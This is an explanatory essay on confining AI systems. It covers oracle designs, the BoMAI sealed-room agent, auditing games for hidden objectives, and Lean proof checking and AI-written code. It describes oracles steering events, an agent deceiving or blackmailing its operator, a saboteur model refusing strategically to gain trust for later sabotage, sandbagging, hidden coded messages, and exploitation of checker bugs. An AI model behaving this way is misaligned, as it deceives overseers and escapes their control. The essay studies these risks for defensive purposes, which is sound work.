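In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to either kind of oracle. One example in the announcement, *Contest*, is the question of which research team to fund. The operators commit to choosing two teams at random if an erasure occurs, funding both for a year and comparing their work. A single erasure would therefore cost as much as funding one team for two years. Some entrants misunderstood how the oracles worked, and Armstrong had to remind entrants that every question must include an automated way to check the answer.

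According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle were to have it predict what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. The operators could then read the result without waiting for the work. The answer could be much richer than a number, but if it was erased, people would have to do the work so that the scorer had something to compare it with. The oracle would also have no reason to go beyond what those people could have done.

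### Steering events with "yes" and "no"

Five years before the oracle paper, Armstrong and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom raised a more basic objection. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), they argued that an oracle could steer events even if it could answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

Suppose a regulator asks whether a bank will fail within the year. "Yes" may start a run that ruins a sound bank, and "no" may keep an unsound one open until it does more damage. The regulator has already decided how to act on each answer, so the oracle doesn't need to make an argument. Schroeder de Witt's warning about the harm a single well-chosen bit can do also applies to this channel, which the operators opened deliberately.

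The objection points to a limit of Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, which requires an approved list to rule out only escape. An oracle that aimed to weaken the banking system could do so through approved answers without leaving the box.

The best reply is to restrict the questions as well as the answers. A bad answer does little harm if the operators can check it before relying on it and can reverse whatever they do in response. A chemist might ask which of 32 compounds will speed up a reaction most, then test the chosen one in a sealed vessel, losing only an afternoon if the oracle is wrong. If the chemist also decides beforehand what to do after each possible answer, the harm from any one question is at most that of the worst of those actions. But in the regulator's case, no quick test will show whether the bank would have failed, and nobody can undo a bank run.

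This reply works well for isolated technical questions but weakens over a long series. Several compounds might pass the chemist's test, and the oracle could still choose among them. "Undetermined" is especially hard to check, because the operators cannot tell whether the oracle does not know the answer or is withholding it. Over hundreds of questions, an oracle whose "yes" and "no" answers were always truthful could still push research in one direction by claiming ignorance about the alternatives. The operators could catch some of this by mixing in questions whose answers they already know, but a capable oracle might recognise those.

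### What the restrictions cost

A low-bandwidth oracle can pick the best of 32 listed ideas but can't add its own, so the person who writes the list does much of the thinking. Lengthening the list helps only to a limited extent. A list of a million entries gives only about 20 bits per answer, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each entry would need nearly a year and a half of full-time work to approve it.

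Even so, a few bits can be very valuable. A drug company would pay well to know which of 32 candidate drugs will succeed in trials. But the operators cannot determine the oracle's reward until the trial ends, which may take years, and the design does not let them combine its answer with others in the meantime. When answers can be tested quickly, the operators can ask many questions, but people could usually have found those answers themselves by trying every option.

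*FHE Can't Save Us* argues that AI companies develop AI mainly to deploy it, and that none would voluntarily pay even ten times the usual cost of training for a cryptographic box. An approved list adds almost nothing to the computing bill, so the objection about cost does not apply, but the list would remove most of what the companies sell. Their customers pay for essays, code and agents that carry out long tasks on live systems, and nobody can approve all the possible results in advance. If only one company adopted the restriction, it would probably lose those customers to competitors.

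Developers are more likely to accept fixed lists for tasks that need only fixed answers. Language models already sort messages into categories and rate other models' work numerically, and a list of permitted labels doesn't make them less useful for those tasks. A company could also start a newly trained model on checkable questions with fixed answers and allow open-ended ones only after learning more about the model, much as Yampolskiy's protocol moves from stricter to looser levels. Permanently limiting a general-purpose model to a fixed list would be much harder to justify to customers or investors.

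## The sealed-room agent and the problem of unknown objectives

An operator who allows more than a fixed list of answers needs another way to tell a harmful answer from a useful one. Lampson's customer can define a breach because a hostile service has one aim, to get the customer's data to the service's owner. If anything the owner can observe depends on that data, the service has leaked. The customer can apply this definition without knowing anything else about the service or its author.

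A trained AI model may have an objective that nobody knows. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, rather than writing an objective into it, and models with quite different objectives could earn the same scores. Which outputs are dangerous depends on the objective, so an operator who doesn't know the objective can't list them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained test models with 14 hidden behaviours. One model slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another hides coded messages about the welfare of AI in its output, but only when it takes its task to be producing synthetic data. A reviewer checking policy advice for bias would miss the coded messages.

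One response is to build an agent whose objective is known and gives it no reason to affect the outside world.

### A reward that ends when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed such an agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and called it BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. They extended the design in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, so it chooses its actions to get as much numerical reward as it can. A very capable reinforcement learner might get more reward by seizing control of the reward than by doing its task. If it could overpower everyone who might interfere, it could give itself the maximum reward indefinitely.

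BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room, with the operator inside. It works in episodes:

1. The operator starts an episode, and the door locks.
2. BoMAI prints a short text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. This repeats for a set number of steps.
3. The operator can press a button to leave early. The episode then ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0.
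4. The operator leaves. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it.

BoMAI tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. While the door is closed, no information can leave the room, so BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, when the episode's rewards are already final. Suppose BoMAI could earn 9 points by doing its task well, or 6 points by spending part of the episode persuading the operator to copy it onto the internet the next day. It would choose the 9 points, because the copy adds nothing to this episode's total. Persuading the operator to open the door early would also reduce its reward.

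BoMAI has no incentive to seek release, so its operator doesn't have to resist that kind of persuasion, as Yudkowsky's gatekeepers did. Cohen and colleagues put the operator in the room because some tasks, such as constructing a good argument, need a human judge, and they don't count the operator as a safeguard.

### What the theorem proves

This reasoning assumes that BoMAI understands how its rewards work, but it has to learn this by comparing possible models of the world with its experience. The reward could be the number the operator types or the number the computer stores, and if nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, both models fit the record. But a stored number can be changed later (Cohen and colleagues describe the rewards as "set in silicon" rather than in stone), so the second model gives BoMAI a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that would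 change it.

Their solution is to make BoMAI favour world-models that need little memory during an episode. Each world-model is a program with two working spaces. During an episode, it can use only a limited space of ℓ cells. Between episodes it can use an unlimited space, but it cannot produce any rewards. A program in which the rewards depend on outside events must therefore calculate those events during the episode and fit them into the limited space. A program that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can leave that work for later. In the 2019 version, the weight that BoMAI gives a program at the start falls with the space it uses:

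weight ∝ β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1.

If β is ½, each extra cell halves the weight, so a program that needs 20 more cells starts with about a millionth of the weight.

A world-model is *benign*, roughly, if an episode's rewards do not depend in it on outside events that the episode's actions caused. An agent that plans with a benign model sees nothing to gain outside. The main safety theorem, Eventual Benignity, is that as β approaches 0, the following probability approaches 1:

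P(after some episode i₀, BoMAI always plans with a benign world-model).

Designers can therefore make eventual safety as likely as they want by penalising memory heavily enough. But the theorem puts no limit on i₀, so BoMAI might plan with a dangerous model for the first thousand episodes or billion. For this period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument, which they admit some readers may consider "hand-waving". They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door stops the reward, and to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

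Cohen and colleagues also proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, but less and less often. The proof assumes that the true world is among the models BoMAI considers. To guarantee that, BoMAI would have to consider something like every possible computer program and simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. No real computer could do this, and they call the algorithm "wildly intractable". They offer it as a theoretical design whose safety features might carry over to practical systems.

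The safety theorem also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign takes more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks, comparing the smallest neural networks that had performed above the median on each. Larger tasks tended to need larger networks. A task with two state variables needed a layer 20 units wide and one with 24 needed 1,600 units, but another with 24 needed only 400. The experiment also compared unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption is about adding an outside world to a model of the same room. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this still has to be tested.

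The room must also work. It is designed to block all known ways for information to travel, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

### The room depends on the agent's objective

Lampson's barrier is meant to keep data from ever reaching the owner. BoMAI's room lets answers out at the end of every episode, when the operator leaves with whatever BoMAI has written. The room is meant to ensure that the reward is final before BoMAI can affect anything outside. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule of settling an oracle's reward one answer at a time has a similar purpose. This kind of box works by removing an incentive, because an agent that pursues only the current reward gains nothing by affecting anything outside.

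The room would not protect anyone from an agent with a different objective. Suppose the agent wants as many copies of itself as possible to be running next year. Given the same choice as before, it would give up three points of reward to get the operator to copy it onto the internet. The operator would still carry the message out even if the lock and the walls worked perfectly.

BoMAI's objective is known because it is written as a formula. A neural network trained with BoMAI's schedule of rewards may not have that objective. Training favours behaviour that earns reward, and a network with a different objective may behave the same way for as long as doing so helps it achieve that objective.

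Even with the right objective, BoMAI would be indifferent to the outside world, so it would have no reason to avoid harming it. It would earn reward for convincing the operator, whether or not its answer was correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider such deception dangerous, because operators who discover a faulty answer can learn from it and ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal. But this underestimates the harm a faulty answer could do before operators discover the fault, for example if the answer was a drug design and people had already taken the drug.

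They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They argue that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing in the outside world afterwards, since BoMAI can act there only through the operator. This would work, but the operator then couldn't use anything BoMAI had produced in that episode.

### Searching for objectives in trained models

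Before developers can rely on a trained model's objective, they have to find out what it is. Researchers use auditing games to test whether they can do this. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another group tries to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game of this kind in 2025. Three of their four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its objective was to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, the program that grades answers during training. The trainers first gave it documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. They then trained it to act on 47 of these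 biases and to hide that it was doing so.

The resulting behaviour included adding chocolate to recipes and avoiding telling people to see a doctor. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the model also asked for tips. Someone who didn't know the objective would be unlikely to list chocolate as a warning sign. An auditor who knows the objective can see that these habits have a single cause and can predict others.

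Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in this game depended heavily on access to the training data. With that access, auditors could find the documents about the fictional study. Real training data might contain nothing so revealing, and outside auditors may not get to see it.

AI systems can also act as auditors. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, had an AI agent investigate the same model. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel.

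In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. One modified copy of the model turns a set of internal numbers into a short text, and a second modified copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which pushes the text to carry information about the numbers. Agents with this tool could find the model's objective without seeing any training data. For example, when an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, the tool's descriptions might mention known reward-model biases.

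The tool sometimes invents details, and a version trained on a later stage of the model's processing did not mention reward models. The auditors' assumptions also affected the results. Agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the first batch, which contained the invented documents. The agents with full access mostly searched the later data because they expected the problem to have started there.

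#### Models that hide, and models that don't

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing more broadly, on 56 models. They gave each of the 14 behaviours to four models, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent, which knew there was something to find, investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second AI write many opening passages for the model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format.

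Results were much worse for models that learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Success averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that deliberately added behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during training.

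Auditors did well against models that made no effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test in which a researcher and an automated agent had two hours to sort three saboteurs from two harmless models. They classified all five correctly. The agent alone exposed only one saboteur. It had found incriminating behaviour by the other two, but this was lost when thousands of conversations were summarised. The researcher found it by reading the most suspicious conversations.

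One of those conversations shows why judging a model's objective by individual outputs can be useless. A supposed employee ordered a saboteur to release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur privately considered that this might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later, then refused. An honest model would have given the same answer, so no check on the answer alone could have told them apart.

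Auditors did badly at identifying models that had learned to score below their ability on tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that auditors in a game run by AISI classified only one of five models correctly. They got two right once they were allowed to train the models, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises an audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they found such signs in more than 5% of the transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. These figures are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test.

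#### What a clean audit is worth

Newer methods depend less on getting a model to misbehave in conversation. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a search for three planted objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, in two families of models. In all six runs, the internal feature that best separated transcripts showing the objective from ordinary ones corresponded to that objective. But the researchers already had transcripts showing the objective. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require knowing what triggers a behaviour. It reveals hidden behaviour by briefly retraining a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. The method has worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods.

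Findings in all these games can be checked against a known answer, but auditors who find nothing in a real model can't check whether they missed something. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a dangerous hidden objective and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find 58% of such objectives, a clean audit reduces the chance that a model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If they find 22%, the chance falls only to 8%. These reductions are useful, but they are a weak basis for trusting a box that is safe only if the model has the right objective. Developers could not fully explain some of what their agents did in 2026, even after seeing the misbehaviour.

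### Whether confinement needs a motive at all

A defender of the older theory can reply that a program's objective shouldn't matter, because Lampson's method, like the seL4 proof, is designed for the worst possible program.

A worst-case method needs a definition of the bad outcome. Covert channels have one, because a leak occurs when the customer's data affects what the owner sees. No similar definition works for the AI's permitted answer, because the operator wants that answer to depend on what the AI has worked out. Assuming the worst about the AI's objective doesn't help either. Any essay, plan or program would serve some conceivable aim, so a rule that guarded against every aim would forbid every open-ended answer.

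The reply is stronger if it relies on a definition of harm instead of a motive. If the rule is that a program must never delete a customer's files, an operator can check for that without asking why an AI might want to delete them. Ideally, a general checker would determine whether running any given program would harm people. The operator would then not need to know the AI's objective or write a separate rule for each kind of harm.

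### Why no checker can judge every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that such a checker is impossible in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They built on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose that a perfect checker, Harm(R, D), could always determine whether program R, given input D, would harm people. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm that does two things:

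1. It runs T on I, in isolation, so that this step harms nobody.
2. If T stops, it runs a routine called HarmHumans, which does harm people.

HaltHarm harms people if T stops and is harmless if T runs forever, so the checker's verdict on HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops. This would work for every T and I, which means the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. The checker therefore can't exist.

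For example, T might search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, stopping only if it found positive whole numbers for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with *n* greater than 2. To judge HaltHarm, the checker would have to settle the theorem. Mathematicians proved it after more than 350 years, so this T never stops and this version of HaltHarm is harmless. People can therefore know that one particular program is safe even though no procedure works for all programs. They also didn't have to run the program to find out, although Alfonseca and colleagues argue that any solution would have to simulate the program it was judging.

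Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can predict what some programs will do. They doubt that this helps with superintelligence, because formal verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that, at best, deciding whether a machine is harmful will always involve a small rate of error.

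The impossibility theorem defines containment as stopping every harmful program and allowing every harmless one, so it treats both kinds of error as failures. If the controller may refuse some harmless programs, the impossibility disappears. It could run only programs that come with a proof of safety. It would then reject many harmless programs, but it would never allow one that violated the property in the proof. The theorem does not establish how many useful programs such a controller would reject, which matters most in practice.

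Containment doesn't always require predicting what a program will do, as the seL4 proof shows. The impossibility proof doesn't depend on intelligence, so it also applies to the services Lampson wanted to confine and to the apps on a phone. His rules required controlling the channels through which a service could send data, not working out what the service would do with it.

The proof also leaves out the hardest part of judging a boxed AI. It assumes that harm is an explicit operation in the program, but a boxed AI prints text, and any harm comes later, when a person acts on it. BoMAI's episodes have a time limit, so Turing's result doesn't prevent anyone with a copy of the program, its inputs and its random numbers from running it for that long to see what it would print. But they would still have to work out what would happen if somebody followed the advice.

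A designer needs to judge only the program that will go into the box, not every possible program, and can choose to build one that people can analyse. Cohen and colleagues did this with BoMAI, although their proof covers only the long run and the agent can't run on any real computer. Lampson accepted a similar compromise when he allowed confinement to stop some honest programs from working. For current AI models, the compromise would be much more severe, because it would rule out the ones people most want to use.

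## AI-written proofs and code as open-ended output

People mostly want AI models to give answers that nobody could list beforehand. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each pick can carry up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token answer can carry up to about 16,600 bits, compared with 5 bits for an oracle that picks one of 32 company names.

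Most sequences of tokens are gibberish, and real text is partly predictable, so the practical figure is lower. But even if each token carried only one bit, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible 1,000-token answers. A billion reviewers each approving a billion answers every second since the Big Bang would have approved fewer than 10³⁶.

The operator's remaining option is to require every answer to pass a test. This works well only if passing the test settles everything the operator cares about. Mathematical proof comes closest to this.

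### One bit from a proof of any length

A formal proof justifies every step from the axioms and the rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. Hales (2026) describes how AI has changed how much work it takes to write one in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, and one person reading a line every ten seconds would need about 18 years of full-time work to read it.

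Nobody has to read it. Both companies and mathematicians now mostly use Lean, a programming language for proofs with a small checking program at its core, which Lean's users call the kernel. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.) An operator can use Lean with a boxed AI as follows:

1. The operator writes the statement of the theorem in Lean.
2. The AI writes a proof.
3. The kernel checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof.
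4. The operator keeps the verdict and deletes the proof.

Having the operator write the statement and delete the AI's proof comes closer to Lampson's masking rule than a fixed list of answers does. The operator determines the whole content of the message by writing the statement, and the AI determines only whether it arrives, so one bit gets through. If the AI had a free two-way choice in each of 13 million lines, it could hide 13 million bits in the proof, but deleting the proof would remove them. Christiano's cryptographic box had trouble with theorems that have many valid proofs because its operators decrypted the proof and read it.

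The AI could still send information through the timing of its answer. If the verdict can arrive in any of 1,024 different minutes, the choice of minute carries another 10 bits. Lampson's enforcement rule addresses this by having the supervisor hold the verdict until a time the operator set in advance.

The remaining bit is also safer than an oracle's "yes", because a sound checker won't accept a proof of a false statement. The AI can only withhold a proof, so the lack of one isn't evidence that the statement is false. By choosing which proofs to withhold, the AI could still steer research a little, as an oracle could by answering "undetermined".

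### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of results with a complete certificate at 42%.

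OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, and OpenAI had cautioned that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

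This single error is weak evidence that checking works, because 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so an error occurring at random would probably have been in one of them. The better reason to trust the checked results is how a checker works. If a proof depends on a wrong sign, the kernel rejects it at the line where the sign matters.

### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

A checker establishes that the proof proves the statement in the file. Somebody still has to compare that statement with the one in the paper. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, though anyone who saw "checked in Lean" might assume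 that the check covered the main theorem.

Errors can also be hard to see in a statement of one line. Xena gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

If a Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't require a, b and c to be positive, then a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. This mistake is harmless in practice because nobody can prove the false statement, and the failure would lead people to look for the mistake. A condition that is too strict is worse. If someone typed "n ≥ 3 and n ≤ 2", no number would satisfy it, and Lean would accept a short proof that doesn't establish Fermat's theorem for any n.

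Modern mathematics often needs thousands of lines to define its terms. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the objects in the statement. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a classification with a wrongly defined group would probably be false. A successful proof is weaker evidence when a wrong definition would leave the theorem true and make it easy to prove.

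Leech and colleagues noted that, four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena still considered the checks incomplete for many papers but saw no reason to expect them to fail. If the operator writes the formal statement before the AI starts, the risk is limited to the operator's own mistakes, but if the AI writes it, it is also open-ended output that a person has to read.

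#### The explanation that comes with the proof

Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, so they read the proof in English. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that a Lean check may give no support to that text. They took the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1,

and wrote a faulty proof that factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the original expression gives 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to put their argument into Lean. It returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the English proof is still wrong.

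The same kind of mismatch occurs in OpenAI's proof that a fluid subject to an outside force can "blow up" under the Navier–Stokes equations, meaning that some quantity in the solution grows without limit in finite time. At one step, the English paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version uses five and a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They argue that readers should scrutinise the English proof as they would any other paper, but do not claim that it is wrong.

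This doesn't matter to an operator who needs only the theorem, but one who reads the explanation must again judge an essay written by a system with unknown objectives, and the certificate that comes with the essay doesn't cover it.

### Is the checker sound?

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1 eventually. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did an outdated version of nanoda, a second checker that Chris Bailey had written independently.

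de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how it got past both. Lean's kernel dropped certain parts of a definition before checking their types. Nanoda did check those parts but had an unrelated bug, which let a wrong name through in a different kind of expression. The proof placed an expression that the old nanoda would accept in a spot that Lean's kernel never inspected. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after they received a short demonstration of the bug.

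Two checkers with independent flaws are therefore less safe than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Multiplication assumes that errors occur at random, but someone who searches for flaws can build one proof that exploits the flaws in both. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic, that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. But two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence for second checkers, though it comes from a deliberate search for bugs, not from false proofs that anyone had submitted.

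The kernel's result also has to pass through other software to reach the operator's screen. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up pieces of text, and Ilunga's company found it while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that standard set theory contains none. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Con-leche can check all of Lean's main library, 2.5 million lines of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026)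 recounts how mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

An AI wrote con-leche, a checker that people now use on the work of other AIs. Lean's older kernel, which people wrote, checked the proof about con-leche, which makes this arrangement less circular. A flaw in that kernel would matter only if the proof depended on it. Breitner also considers the threat of AI agents exploiting bugs in Lean theoretical so far, having seen none try unless somebody asked them to. That is reassuring about current models, but an operator who doesn't know a model's objective can't rule out that it would exploit such a bug.

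A Lean file can also include small programs that run while the computer processes it, so a Lean proof can't safely be treated as inert text. The July bug was reachable only through such a program, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that a malicious one could have made the kernel accept any theorem. Xena describes sandboxing Anthropic's 13 million lines before compiling them, because AI-written code could in theory delete every file on the machine. Lean's newer checking command also uses a sandbox by default, exporting the finished proof and rechecking it there.

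### Code, which acts when somebody runs it

An operator can delete a proof once a checker accepts it, but an accepted program still has to be run. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was producing more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Programmers usually judge code by testing it, and tests cover only some of what a program can do. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If the function misbehaves only when its first input equals one particular number, a million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding that number. A program that misbehaves only after a certain date would pass every test run before that date.

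Honest mistakes can hide in the same way. In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen discuss AI-written kernels, which are programs for graphics processors. The leading models now easily pass most of KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing tasks, and their programs are getting faster and more complicated. Yet the benchmark accepts a program if it passes a fixed set of tests, and researchers have paid much less attention to whether the programs are correct.

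The natural remedy is to treat code like mathematics, with the operator writing a specification and the AI supplying a program and a proof that the program meets it. This works where people can say exactly what they want, as the seL4 team could, but a specification can easily omit something. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input rules this out, but the program could still meet both conditions while copying the list to a stranger or signalling its contents through the time it takes. The specification would have to exclude these too, and excluding the timing channel requires modelling the hardware.

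The people who borrowed Lampson's theory for boxing had the AI in mind, but the theory also applies to programs the AI writes. Once an operator runs such a program on private data, it is a service in Lampson's original sense, and the operator can confine it by his 1973 rules. Applying those rules to the AI does not confine the program, because Lampson's transitivity rule covers only programs that the confined program calls. A boxed AI doesn't need to call the program it has written. The operator takes the program out of the box and runs it, often with far more access than the AI had.

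### Ken Thompson's compiler

Reading the code carefully might seem to be enough, if anyone had the time. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system (and not the Thompson of the evolved circuit), argued in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, that it is not. People write programs as readable source code, and a compiler translates this into the instructions that the machine runs. The attack has three steps:

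1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the translation. The login source looks innocent, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the trick.
2. The attacker adds a second change. When the compiler recognises its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and restores the original source code.

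From then on, every compiler built from the clean source contains the trick, and so does every login program, but nobody can find it by reading source code. Thompson concluded that trusting a program ultimately depends on trusting the people who made it and its tools.

A partial defence is to compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the source again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler's own. If the compilers are otherwise predictable, a difference reveals tampering. Lean's developers use similar reasoning. de Moura acknowledges that con-leche could still go wrong through a bug in the compiler that built it, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and then proved that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both compilers, which makes this a strong argument against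 accidental errors. The argument covers sabotage only if the two compilers have different authors, and an AI that had written large parts of both would remove that assurance.

Jonathan Millen, who worked on covert channels for years, told Muehlhauser in an interview that the main requirement for a secure system was simple: "don't let the enemy program your computer". He added that preventing that was the hard part. Computers can already use a tamper-resistant chip to check at start-up that nobody has altered their software. Millen pointed out that this shows only that the software is genuine, not that it is correct. If an AI wrote a flaw into the original, the software would still pass this check.

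AI companies are letting their models program the computers that run, test and monitor those models, even though the companies can't fully determine the models' objectives. They are not knowingly breaking Millen's rule, since nobody has established that the models are enemies.

### Biba's integrity rules

A security theorist could reply that writers on AI boxing chose the wrong precedent. Confinement is about secrecy, while the danger in AI-written proofs and code is that they bring in something harmful. Computer security has had rules for that almost as long. Kenneth Biba set them out in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977).

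The military rules for secrecy prevent a program at the Secret level from reading Top Secret files, and a Top Secret program from writing to Secret ones. Biba turned them upside down. Every program and file gets an integrity level, which expresses how far people can rely on it. Writing i(s) for the level of a program and i(f) for the level of a file:

- the program may read the file only if i(f) ≥ i(s);
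- the program may write to the file only if i(s) ≥ i(f).

Suppose a company puts its AI at level 1 and the system that builds its software releases at level 3. The AI can't alter anything in the build system, and the build system can't take in anything the AI has written. The company doesn't need a theory of what the AI is trying to do or an estimate of how many bits it can send. These rules protect the caller from the service, which Lampson's rules weren't designed to do, so the reply is right that older security theory had more to offer than boxing's advocates took from it.

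Applied strictly, though, the rules would stop the company from releasing any AI-written code. Biba also described a looser version in which a program may read less reliable data but then drops to that data's level. In a company where AI writes most of the code, nearly everything would soon drop to level 1.

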